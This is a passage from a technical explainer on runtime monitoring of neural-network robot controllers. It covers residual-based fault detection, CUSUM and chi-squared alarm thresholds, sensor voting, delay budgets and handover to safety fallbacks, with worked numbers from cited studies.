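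A written model is therefore preferable where a good one exists. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) uses a parity relation for the accelerating cavities of an X-ray laser because the cavities already had an accurate model. The method needed no large training set and still worked when the operating conditions changed. The robot's speed equation is only one line, so there is little reason to replace it with a network.

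### Why plant residuals miss bad decisions

The algebra shows why none of these residuals can detect a bad decision. When noise and faults are present, the stacked readings are

```
Y = O x(start) + H U + (effects of noise, disturbances and faults)
```

Substituting this into *r* = *P*(*Y* − *H U*) removes the starting state, because *P O* = 0, and the commands, because *H U* cancels. The result is

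```
r = P × (effects of noise, disturbances and faults)
```

If the model is accurate, the residual is the same whether the controller commands gentle braking or full acceleration. Zhou and Zhu set the input to zero throughout their simulations because it had no effect on any of the residuals.

A plant residual detects faults in the plant, including its sensors and actuators, but contains no information about whether a command was sensible. For example, if the robot obeys a command to accelerate fully from 1 m/s towards a wall, the model predicts 1.20 m/s after five steps and the sensor reads the same, apart from noise.

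### Checking that the network ran correctly

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding the neural network itself to the model. Its interval observer calculates a lower and an upper limit for each part of the state instead of a single estimate. The true state must lie between the two if the disturbances and noise stay within known limits. The observer then calculates which commands the network could produce from readings in that range, and any other command indicates a fault.

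They tested it in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a small neural network kept a car at a safe distance from the one in front. They added an error to the car's acceleration command that swung between −0.3 and +0.3 m/s². A quick, approximate method for calculating the network's range gave limits too wide to reveal the fault. An exact method, which solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, revealed it. The calculations took 6 ms on average, well within the car's 100 ms cycle, but a monitor also needs an upper limit on the calculation time.

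Lan and colleagues falsified the data from the car in front, with errors of up to 5 m in its position or 1 m/s in its speed, and neither method detected the faults. The network's command barely changed, so it stayed within the range. A second check, which compared the measured gap between the cars with the predicted range, revealed both faults. The simulation assumed sensor noise of at most 0.001 m or 0.001 m/s, and realistic noise would widen every range.

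The command check compares the network's output with the range expected from the same network, so it can reveal a computer that runs the network wrongly, for instance after a memory error. But if training has taught the network to accelerate towards walls, full acceleration lies within the expected range and passes. Lan and colleagues also check whether the predicted state stays within safe limits, which can catch a bad command whatever its cause, but only one cycle ahead. The monitor also needs a current copy of the network, so engineers have to update the monitor whenever they retrain the controller.

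### Comparing the command with a second controller

A monitor can check a learned controller's decisions by running a simple reference controller on the same measurements and subtracting the reference command from the learned controller's command. If the learned controller commands full acceleration when the reference commands full braking, something may well be wrong.

The weakness of comparing two controllers' commands is that the commands can differ and both be acceptable. If a robot meets a box in a corridor, one controller may steer left around it and the other right. Either command would avoid the box, but averaging them would drive the robot into it.

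The size of the disagreement also does not measure the danger. When the robot is moving at 1 m/s with a wall 3 m ahead, full braking and full acceleration are both safe for the next cycle, although they differ by 4 m/s². When the wall is 27 cm ahead, the robot still has just enough room to stop after one cycle at a command of zero, but not after one cycle at +0.5 m/s². A threshold low enough to catch the second case would raise constant false alarms in the first.

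A learned controller is useful mainly because it does things the simple controller can't. The better it is, the more often the two will disagree for good reasons. Comparing the two is therefore better suited to recording odd behaviour for engineers to examine than to stopping the robot.

### Checking the command against a verified model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) avoids the problem of two acceptable commands by checking whether a command belongs to a set that engineers have proved safe. The method starts from a model in which the controller may choose any command that meets a stated condition. A proof shows that the plant stays safe whichever of these commands the controller chooses. A theorem prover then turns the model into arithmetic conditions that a monitor can check quickly while the plant runs.

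Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller sets the flow *f*, which can drain or fill the tank by at most one litre per second, and it acts at least once every *ε* seconds. If the level is *x* and the maximum is *m*, the level after *ε* seconds will be at most *x* + *fε*. The flow is therefore safe if

```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
```

where the pipe's limit of 1 also applies. If half a litre of space remains and the controller acts every second, any flow up to 0.5 litres per second passes. The learned controller is free to fill the tank quickly, slowly or not at all. Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would be useless, since by then it is too late.

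ModelPlex produces three checks:

- The controller monitor applies the condition above to each command before it takes effect, and replaces a command that fails.
- The model monitor checks whether the latest measurements fit the model. For the tank, the new level should equal the old level plus flow multiplied by time, with some tolerance, so this is a residual test.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the plant would stay safe until the next cycle even if it departed from the model by a stated amount.

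The equivalent condition for the robot is that it must still be in the recoverable set one cycle after the command. In the earlier example, the robot is moving at 1.8 m/s with a wall 90 cm ahead, and the controller commands full acceleration. The monitor accepts the first command because one cycle later the robot would have 86.4 cm left and need 84.6 cm to stop. It rejects a second such command, after which the robot would have 82.6 cm left and need 88.4 cm. Instead of the second command, it would accept any braking command of about 1.1 m/s² or more. A later section adds the margins for noise and delay.

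The guarantee depends on the model, and Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real plant can differ from the model without limit. If the robot's brakes are weaker than modeled, the braking distances in the condition are wrong, and the model monitor can detect this only once the robot brakes. The check also covers only the dangers in the model and the obstacles that the sensors detect.

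### Checking what the network perceives

When the learned component interprets camera images, its most likely mistake is to misjudge where things are, and a monitor can estimate the same quantity by other means. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration in which a neural network watched the runway through a camera and estimated how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline. The aircraft steered by this estimate. Other programs made their own estimates of the same distance:

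| Source of the estimate | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation (GPS) | Adds up the measured velocity to track the position | Errors build up, and the signal can fail |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | Needs a visible line, as the network does |
| Inertial sensors | Add up measured accelerations | Errors grow quickly, and the starting position must come from another source |

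The system continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence, normally the one from GPS. It then ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest. The system based its orders on the danger of leaving the runway, so a harmless disagreement with the network didn't stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some needless stops.

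To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides show these individual runs but give no rates of missed detections or false alarms, so they don't establish how often the arrangement works.

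The three estimates are not fully independent. The vision program corrected the GPS position, and the inertial estimate started from whichever of the two was better. If the vision program mistook a different line for the centreline, its error could spread to both of the other estimates. The inertial estimate can't replace the other two for long, because an error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

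Another program checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. The system used this check to decide when the network could take over again after a slowdown or stop. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes one such check, in which a second network compresses each image and tries to rebuild it. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so this check is weaker evidence than a separate measurement of position.

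Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network they check. This is easier on a runway because the centreline doesn't move, so a database can record its position. A database can't record in advance where a person will step into the robot's corridor, so the robot's monitor would need another kind of sensor to check a camera network that looks for people. It could use the robot's existing distance sensor, but that would confirm only that something was in the way.

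## Turning residuals into alarms

The monitor needs a rule for deciding when noisy residuals indicate a fault. Every rule trades false alarms against detection delay, because waiting for more readings makes a false alarm less likely but lets a real fault continue longer. Designers usually decide first how many false alarms they can accept, then look for the rule that detects the important faults soonest.

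Statisticians often state the limit on false alarms as an average run length, the average number of samples until an alarm when nothing is wrong. For the robot, one false alarm per 1,000 hours is an average run length of 180 million samples. False alarms come at random, so the chance of at least one is about 0.8% in an eight-hour shift and 63% in 1,000 hours. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two alternatives, which limit the chance of any false alarm either within a stated period or over the monitor's whole life. A limit per shift is easier to explain to the people who work beside the robot.

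The calculations below assume that a healthy robot's residuals are independent and Gaussian with a mean of zero. Each residual is divided by its standard deviation, so a distance residual of 4 cm counts as 2 if the standard deviation is 2 cm.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds a fixed threshold in either direction. If the threshold is three standard deviations, 0.27% of healthy samples trigger an alarm, which is a false alarm about every 7 seconds at 50 samples a second.

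A constant bias of one standard deviation raises the share to 2.3%, or slightly more than one alarm a second. That is about eight times as many alarms, but any single alarm could come from either the fault or noise. Raising the threshold to 5.8 standard deviations reduces false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, but the monitor would then take about eight hours, on average, to detect the same bias. It would still raise an alarm at once if a distance reading were suddenly wrong by 20 cm, or ten standard deviations. A fixed threshold therefore suits faults that are large from the start, such as a broken cable.

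A detector can look accurate on a single sample and still raise frequent false alarms. In *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues calculated how well a fixed threshold would work for two aircraft altitude sensors read 20 times a second. An alarm sounds when the readings differ by more than 9 metres. If a sensor is faulty, the chance of an alarm on any one sample is 99.95%. If both are healthy, it is 2.71%, which means a false alarm about every two seconds. Sensors fail far less often than that, so nearly every alarm would be false. Wheeler and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate their method, not to recommend a design.

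### Testing several residuals together

A fault may disturb several residuals slightly without pushing any of them over its own threshold. The chi-squared test combines them into one number:

```
z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r
```

*r* is the column of residuals, in their original units, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each one normally varies and how much they vary together. If the residuals are independent, *z* is the sum of their squares, with each residual measured in standard deviations. The monitor raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold.

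*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives the threshold for any number of residuals and any false-alarm rate. For two residuals and a rate *A* per sample, the threshold is −2 ln *A*, which is 11.8 for a rate of 0.27%. If the speed and distance residuals are both at 2.6 standard deviations, neither exceeds 3, but *z* is 13.5 and the monitor raises an alarm. However, a fault that affects only one residual must now push it to 3.4 standard deviations, instead of 3, to raise an alarm.

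The covariance matters when residuals normally move together. Suppose the robot has a speed sensor on each of its two driven wheels, and the floor affects both, so their residuals have a correlation of 0.8. If both residuals are at +2, *z* is only 4.4, because a slope or thick carpet often produces that pattern, but if one is at +2 and the other at −2, *z* is 40. The test is therefore good at detecting faults that break a normal pattern, such as one wheel slipping. It doesn't show which wheel is at fault, so a technician still needs the separate residuals.

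### Counting repeated exceedances

One corrupted message or stray laser reflection can produce a single very large residual. A persistence counter raises an alarm only when several samples exceed the threshold, so one bad reading can't stop the robot.

Requiring three exceedances in a row of a three-standard-deviation threshold raises the average time between false alarms from 7 seconds to about 280 hours. A fault of five standard deviations still triggers an alarm after about three samples, or 60 ms. A bias of one standard deviation takes about 29 minutes to trigger one, so the counter suits large, persistent faults.

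A fault that corrupts every other reading would never produce three exceedances in a row. Requiring three out of the last five catches it, but makes false alarms six times as frequent, at about one every 47 hours. In *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units*, Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues set two limits on the number of exceedances for spacecraft and aircraft sensors. The software marks a sensor as suspect if it exceeds its threshold often enough within a set number of samples, and declares it failed if the count reaches a higher limit. The counter can also fail, as HiMAT's did when it overflowed.

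These figures depend heavily on successive residuals being independent. Successive residuals from the six-reading parity relation that fits a straight line share five readings, so sensor noise alone gives them a correlation of 0.5. After one residual exceeds three standard deviations, the next does so about 6% of the time instead of 0.27%. Three in a row is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault than it would be if the residuals were independent.

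### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

A small bias is hard to see in one sample but pushes every sample in the same direction. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the residuals so that such a bias accumulates:

```
S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + r(i) − k)
alarm when S(i) > h
```

The sum starts at zero, *r(i)* is the residual of sample *i* in standard deviations, and *h* is the threshold. The monitor subtracts the allowance *k* at each sample so that the sum normally falls back towards zero when the residuals contain only noise. This version detects only positive shifts, so the monitor runs a second sum on −*r(i)* to detect negative ones.

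Designers usually set *k* to half the smallest shift they want to find quickly (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*). For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5. On average, a healthy sample then lowers the sum by 0.5, and a faulty one raises it by 0.5.

The threshold follows from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) recommends for its simplicity. If the residual's mean has shifted by *δ* standard deviations, the average number of samples until an alarm is about

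```
(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ = δ − k   and   b = h + 1.166
```

If Δ is zero, the average is *b*². The 1.166 is added because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Setting *δ* to zero gives the average time between false alarms, and setting it to the size of a fault gives the average detection delay.

For the robot, a false alarm rate of one per 1,000 hours requires *h* to be about 17. The monitor then detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 35 samples, or 0.7 seconds. The table compares this with a fixed threshold.

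| Average time between false alarms | Fixed threshold | Its delay for a shift of 1 | CUSUM threshold *h* | Its delay for a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.5 | 1.7 minutes | 10.2 | 0.42 s |
| 100 hours | 5.4 | 1.2 hours | 14.8 | 0.60 s |
| 1,000 hours | 5.8 | 8.1 hours | 17.1 | 0.69 s |
| 10,000 hours | 6.2 | 57 hours | 19.5 | 0.78 s |

The CUSUM figures are for one direction. With a second sum for the other direction, *h* must rise by 0.7 to keep the same total false-alarm rate, which adds 0.03 seconds to the detection delay.

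Making false alarms ten times rarer delays the CUSUM's detection by only about 0.09 seconds. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves that another test's delay also grows with the logarithm of the average run length. A designer who is unsure how many false alarms people will tolerate can therefore aim for fewer without adding much delay.

Published figures support the approximation, at least for short run lengths. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, chose a threshold for which Siegmund's formula gives 200 samples between false alarms and 7.34 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Their simulations gave 198 and 7.31. The robot's 180 million samples are far outside that range. Murguia and Ruths use a more precise method, which divides the sum's range into small steps and calculates the chance of moving from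 each step to every other. With fine enough steps, the answer is as accurate as the designer wants, provided the assumptions about the noise hold.

Murguia and Ruths also apply a CUSUM to the chi-squared value *z*, which combines several residuals and increases when they deviate in any direction. In a healthy system, the average of *z* equals the number of residuals, so the allowance must be larger than that number, or the sum will climb until it raises a false alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) examines another compromise, which is to test *z* over a window of recent samples.

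An attacker who knows the thresholds can also do less against a CUSUM than against a fixed threshold. Murguia and Ruths analyse an attacker who can falsify every sensor and keeps the test statistic just below its alarm level. With a fixed threshold of three standard deviations, this attacker could keep the robot's distance residual at 6 cm indefinitely. With the CUSUM, the residual could briefly be large, but its long-run average could not exceed *k*, or 1 cm.

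### Voting among redundant sensors

Comparing two sensors for the same quantity can reveal that one is wrong, and comparing three can reveal which one. Zanetti and colleagues apply this to four inertial measurement units, which measure acceleration and rotation. The score for unit 1 is

```
e1 = (3 y1 − y2 − y3 − y4) / √12
```

where *y1* to *y4* are the four readings. The true value cancels out, and dividing by √12 gives the score the same standard deviation as a single reading. If any score exceeds the threshold, the unit with the largest score is the suspect. After one unit fails, the remaining three can still identify a second failure. The last two can reveal a third failure but not which unit caused it.

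With three speed sensors on the robot, the equivalent score is (2*y1* − *y2* − *y3*)/√6. If one sensor reads 0.10 m/s too high, its score averages 4.1 standard deviations and the others average 2.0. Voting works well for a fault in a single sensor, including a slow drift that an observer would gradually absorb. The drift still has to grow large enough to stand out from the noise, so the monitor can feed the scores into a CUSUM.

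Voting fails when several sensors are wrong in the same way. Three sensors on one slipping wheel will agree on the wrong speed, and ice can block several of an aircraft's air pressure probes at once. Using different kinds of sensors reduces this risk. Wheeler and colleagues describe the same principle in the Boeing 777's flight computers, which use different types of processor and different compilers for the control software.

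### What breaks the calculation

The figure of one false alarm per 1,000 hours depends on the assumptions behind it. The next table applies the same formula to the robot's one-directional CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 17.1) when one assumption at a time is wrong.

| Departure from the assumptions | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours |
| Ten independent tests instead of one | 100 hours |
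| Noise 10% larger than assumed | 55 hours |
| Clock error of 1 ms at 2 m/s | 40 hours |
| Correlation of 0.2 between each residual and the next | Roughly 4 hours |
| Floor that slopes by 1% | 14 seconds |
| Clock error of 10 ms at 2 m/s | 0.7 seconds |

A clock error of 10 ms at top speed shifts the distance residual by 2 cm, or one standard deviation, which affects the CUSUM in the same way as a sensor fault of that size. A healthy robot would raise an alarm soon after reaching top speed. This applies when the predicted distance doesn't depend on the wrongly stamped readings, for example when it comes from a map. An observer that corrects itself with those readings would absorb a constant error. Even a 1 ms error, which meets the target, makes false alarms 25 times as frequent, although it shifts the residual by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

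The slope is a model error that shifts the Kalman filter's speed innovation by 0.01 m/s, or 0.45 standard deviations. This nearly cancels the allowance *k* of 0.5, so noise soon pushes the sum over the threshold *h*. Raising *h* helps little because the sum has almost no downward drift. The designer should add the slope to the model, perhaps using a tilt sensor to measure it, or increase *k* and accept that the test will miss smaller faults.

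Noise averages out more slowly when successive residuals are correlated. Whitening corrects for this by removing the part of each residual that the previous one predicts. For a correlation of 0.2 that fades steadily over later samples, the monitor tests *r*(*i*) − 0.2*r*(*i* − 1) instead of *r*(*i*) and recalculates the standard deviation. This restores the false-alarm rate but shrinks a constant bias from 1 standard deviation to about 0.82, so detection takes about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.7. The innovations of a Kalman filter with a correct model need no whitening.

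Thresholds, like the tolerance for clock error, can vary with operating conditions. For a clock error of 1 ms, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 at top speed restores an average of at least 1,000 hours between false alarms, but increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation to 0.85 seconds. A possible clock error of 10 ms would require a *k* of 1.5, and the test could then no longer reliably detect a 2 cm fault at top speed.

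Zanetti and colleagues vary their thresholds in much the same way. Their formula for the expected error includes sensor scale errors, which grow with acceleration or rotation, and timestamp errors, which grow with the rate of change. The formula needs a measurement of the motion, and a wildly high reading from a faulty unit could raise the threshold enough to hide the fault. They therefore use the unit whose reading is closest to the average, assuming that only one unit fails at a time.

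False alarms add up when a robot runs many tests, but this problem is simpler to fix. If ten tests should produce one false alarm per 1,000 hours in total, each test gets a limit of one per 10,000 hours. For a CUSUM, this adds only 0.09 seconds of delay. False alarms also add up across a fleet, so 100 robots with one per 1,000 hours each will together produce one every ten hours.

### Calibrating on healthy runs

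Engineers can replace many of these assumptions with measurements by recording the robot while it works properly. The recordings should cover the loads, floors, speeds and network traffic that the robot will encounter. Engineers then use them to estimate each residual's mean, standard deviation and correlation under each condition. They run the complete test on other recordings, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

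Recordings are rarely long enough to confirm a low false-alarm rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are at least 1,000 hours apart on average, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of recordings without a false alarm. They can instead count alarms at lower thresholds and extrapolate. If the Gaussian calculation is right, 100 hours of recordings should produce about 100 alarms at *h* = 10.2 and about 10 at *h* = 12.5.

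Suppose the recordings produce 300 and 100 alarms instead. Alarms then fall only threefold, not tenfold as calculated, probably because the residuals are correlated or contain more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would. If that trend continues, one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires an *h* of about 27, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 1.1 seconds. This extrapolation is uncertain, but it is safer than keeping a threshold based on a calculation that the recordings contradict. Some methods avoid the Gaussian assumption. *E-detectors* (2022), for example, constructs tests with a guaranteed average run length for much broader families of distributions.

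A monitor that keeps updating its reference for normal behavior from recent data can hide a fault. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that once both the reference data and the current data come from after the change, no difference remains to detect. If the robot's monitor compared each second with the previous minute, a jump of 0.02 m/s in a speed sensor's readings would look normal again about a minute later. Franck and colleagues note that industrial quality control normally takes the healthy average from a target value or an initial set of data, while methods for detecting changes in machine learning data often average everything so far, including the current sample. A fixed reference from known healthy runs is safer for the robot, and engineers can recalibrate it after maintenance.

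### Running a slow test beside a fast limit check

A test must combine more samples to find a smaller fault, which can make it slower to detect a large one. The CUSUM above would rarely find a bias of 0.2 standard deviations, because its allowance of 0.5 removes more than the bias adds. A one-minute average could find it. Averaging 3,000 independent residuals reduces the standard deviation to 0.018, so a limit of 0.1 would produce few false alarms.

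But if the speed sensor suddenly read ten standard deviations too high, the one-minute average would need 30 faulty samples to reach that limit, which takes 0.6 seconds. The robot could travel 1.2 m in that time. A fixed threshold of 5.8 would raise an alarm on the first faulty sample. The CUSUM would usually need two, which adds 20 ms, or 4 cm of travel.

For this reason, Zanetti and colleagues run two tests on the same measurements. One smooths the data heavily to find constant or slowly growing errors, and the other smooths it lightly to find abrupt changes. In their simulation, a small error in one unit's rotation reading began to grow after 40 seconds. The test with heavy smoothing increasingly marked that unit as suspect, and the software then declared it failed. They show only this fault, so the simulation doesn't establish how often either test would miss a fault or raise a false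 alarm.

A combined Shewhart-CUSUM runs a fixed threshold alongside a CUSUM, and *The CUSUM algorithm* (2014) lists it among the standard extensions. For the robot, allowing each of the two tests one false alarm per 2,000 hours keeps the total near one per 1,000. This raises the fixed threshold from 5.8 to 5.9 and makes the CUSUM take about 0.03 seconds longer to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The fixed threshold also works from the first valid residual after the robot starts, before the monitor has a minute of data to average.

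## Budgeting the delay and handing over to the fallback

When the monitor detects a danger, the robot keeps moving until its brakes take hold, and the learned controller still controls it for part of that time. The monitor therefore has to hand over early enough to leave room for both the delay and the stop.

### The handover condition

If braking began instantly, the monitor could wait until the robot reached the edge of the recoverable set, where the distance to the obstacle equals *v*²/4. With a total delay of *T* seconds, the monitor has to consider where the plant could be *T* seconds later. It can leave the learned controller in command only while

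```
Reach(X, T) ⊆ R
```

*R* is the recoverable set, and *X* contains every state that fits the latest readings, allowing for noise. Reach(*X*, *T*) contains every state the plant could be in after *T* seconds, whatever the controller commands in the meantime. If any of those states lies outside *R*, the fallback might take over too late.

The robot's monitor receives a copy of each command but can't block one, so it has to allow for the worst case, which is full acceleration towards the obstacle. A robot that starts at speed *v* then reaches *v* + 2*T* and covers *vT* + *T*² metres before the brakes take hold. It needs another (*v* + 2*T*)²/4 metres to stop. Adding the two distances gives the handover condition for an obstacle at distance *d*:

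```
d ≥ v²/4 + 2vT + 2T²
```

Few plants have a formula this short. For the others, a computer has to approximate the recoverable set, and the result is usually too small, which causes needless handovers. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the set during operation. After a handover, their system checks whether the fallback could have recovered from the state the learned controller was heading for. If so, it adds that state to the set and no longer intervenes there. If not, it searches for a short series of commands that leads back into the known set and adds them to the fallback as a patch. The fallback is already in command by then, so the search can take longer than one control cycle.

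### Adding up the delay

The robot's total delay is 150 ms:

| Part of the delay | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A danger that appears just after one reading waits for the next | 20 ms |
| Buffering | The reading reaches the monitor, possibly late | 45 ms |
| Computing | The monitor evaluates the handover condition | 5 ms |
| Detection | One reading is enough for a limit check | 0 ms |
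| Transmission | The alarm reaches the motor drive | 10 ms |
| Actuation | The drive responds and the braking force builds up | 70 ms |

The monitor checks the stopping distance as soon as a reading arrives, so it rarely loses the full 45 ms. The budget still includes all 45 ms because one reading in a thousand takes longer. When readings stop, the delay grows. At the robot's 100 ms limit on data age, the total is 185 ms, because the age of the newest reading replaces the budget's first two entries.

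Every entry in the delay budget should be a worst case, because averages can be far lower. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, timed 81,749 handover decisions on a mobile robot. The average decision took 0.028 ms and the longest took 4.13 ms, about 150 times as long.

Actuation takes up nearly half of the robot's delay budget, and a faster computer would not shorten it. Engineers can measure it by ordering a stop and recording when the wheels begin to slow down. They should repeat the test with a full load and a low battery.

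### What the delay costs in distance

| Speed when the danger appears | No delay | Speed holds for 150 ms | Controller accelerates for 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.14 m | 0.26 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.40 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.30 m | 1.65 m |

The 1.65 m applies only if the learned controller's software alone enforces the 2 m/s limit. With a faulty controller, the robot could then reach 2.3 m/s before the brakes took hold. If the motor drive enforces the limit instead, the robot needs 1.30 m.

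Sensor noise adds to these distances. At three standard deviations, the true speed could be 0.06 m/s higher than measured and the obstacle 6 cm closer. Allowing for both raises the required distance at 2 m/s from 1.65 m to 1.78 m. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s adds nearly 2 m more, because the robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop from the moment the danger appears.

These margins restrict what the robot can do. Even a stationary robot fails the condition within about 12 cm of an obstacle, because its controller might suddenly accelerate it. A robot that has to dock at a shelf needs a separate mode in which the motor drive enforces a very low speed.

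The CUSUM takes about 700 ms to detect a fault, so waiting for it would raise the total delay to 850 ms. From 2 m/s, the robot would then need 2.70 m to stop if it held its speed during the delay, or 5.85 m if the controller kept accelerating. The CUSUM is still useful for small sensor faults, because a 2 cm error in the distance reading uses up only 2 cm of the margin while the test runs.

### A delivery robot that needed more warning

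Jäger and colleagues tested a handover condition on a wheeled robot that drives at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within 1 m of a planned path. Their fallback is a simple rule that steers towards a point further along the path. They computed its recoverable set in advance for each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one version of the rule. During the drive, the monitor uses only the curvatures ahead, which gives the controller more freedom than a set that must be valid for every possible bend.

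Every 50 ms, the monitor predicted where the proposed command would take the robot and handed over to the fallback if that state lay outside the set. In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of the path in every run. But the simulation used the same equations as the safety proof, which left out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration.

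Predicting one cycle ahead failed badly on the physical robot. The table lists the largest deviation from the path for each combination of three curvatures and three fallback arrangements.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation, range over the settings |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 250 ms | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 500 ms | 0.6–1.1 m |
| 750 ms | 0.4–0.7 m |

Only the 750 ms prediction kept the robot within 1 m in every setting. Jäger and colleagues found the 750 ms figure by trial and error, so it might not be enough on wet pavement or with a heavier load. A measured delay budget would give a better starting point.

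Jäger and colleagues then put a neural network trained to imitate a human driver in command and set the prediction to 600 ms. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, excluding handovers caused by jumps in the planned path at the start and end. The experiment shows that the arrangement can work with a learned controller, but not how much the monitor contributed, because they report no runs without it and the network might have stayed within 1 m by itself.

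### Switching, filtering or choosing among fallbacks

The simplest handover is a one-way switch, in which the robot brakes and the learned controller stays disconnected until a person resets the system. Engineers have only one transition to verify, but every false alarm strands the robot until someone arrives.

A filter changes a dangerous command just enough to make it safe. In the earlier example of the robot 90 cm from a wall, a switch would respond to the second command for full acceleration by braking at 2 m/s² until the robot stopped. A filter would replace only that command, braking at a little over 1 m/s², and let the next command through if it was safe. The filter must sit between the controller and the motor drive to do this, so it adds its computing time to every command, and if it crashes, the drive receives no commands.

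Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used a filter to stop a robot arm from knocking over nearby objects. A learned model moved the arm according to camera images and written instructions. In each control step, the filter looked for the motion closest to the model's command that satisfied this condition for five parts of the gripper, wrist and forearm:

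```
(rate of change of h) + 10 h ≥ 0
```

Here *h* is the distance between that part of the arm and the object. The part may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm away, but only 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away. The condition has no term for braking distance, so it would let the example robot drive at 2 m/s until it was 20 cm from a wall, although the robot needs 1 m to stop. A filter for the robot would have to use *d* − *v*²/4, the distance left after braking, as *h*.

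In simulations where the object stood still or moved in one of five ways, the filter reduced the share of attempts that disturbed the object from 66% to 27%. The share in which the arm finished its task without disturbing the object rose from 29% to 50%. A physical arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without.

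However, when no motion satisfies all five conditions, Agarwal's software carries out the model's original command, which leaves the arm unprotected. A safety monitor should switch to a fallback at that point. Jäger and colleagues raise two more objections to filters, though they did not test one. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the correction on and off rapidly, and the calculation may not finish in time.

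With several fallbacks, the monitor can choose one that suits the situation. Jäger and colleagues used a slow version of their steering rule, which could recover from more positions, and a fast version, which usually got back to the path sooner. In simulation, having both helped slightly, letting the controller stray an average of 0.44 m before a handover, compared with 0.41 m for the slow version alone and 0.39 m for the fast one. On the physical robot, with a 500 ms prediction, either version alone kept the robot within 1 m, but with both available it exceeded that limit in 3 of 43 handovers, when the monitor switched directly to the fast version.

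Fallbacks can also differ in severity. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor for cars that brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. They tested it in simulation with a learned driving model, and made the model miss obstacles by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all 10 runs, and the monitor prevented every crash. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in 1 of 10 runs with an older monitor that always braked, and in 7 of 10 with the new one, also without a crash.

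The new monitor takes the lane positions from the learned driving model. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. But in their test, both came from the same network, so one misleading image could affect both. They also assumed that lane detection was correct, the sensors worked and obstacles stood still.

Their design can also request a new plan from the controller before overriding the old one. In a separate simulation, the car got past the obstacle this way in 29 of 39 runs. Replanning takes time, so the monitor can wait for a new plan only while the handover condition still holds.

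### Returning control

If the learned controller regains control as soon as the plant is safe, it may cause the same danger again. Suppose the robot approaches a wall at a steady 2 m/s and the fallback starts to brake after the 150 ms delay. By the time the robot has slowed to 1 m/s, it is 60 cm from the wall and the handover condition holds again. If the learned controller then regained control and accelerated, the monitor would have to return control to the fallback almost immediately. The robot would lurch towards the wall, and its brakes would wear out sooner.

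Switching between two controllers can make some plants unstable even if either controller alone would keep them stable. An error may grow briefly under either controller before it shrinks. If each switch comes while the error is still growing, the error never shrinks.

A minimum dwell time prevents rapid switching by keeping one controller in command for a set period. It should apply only to the fallback. If the learned controller also had a minimum period in command, the monitor could not hand over in an emergency.

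The robot could get its learned controller back automatically if

- it has stood still for at least two seconds;
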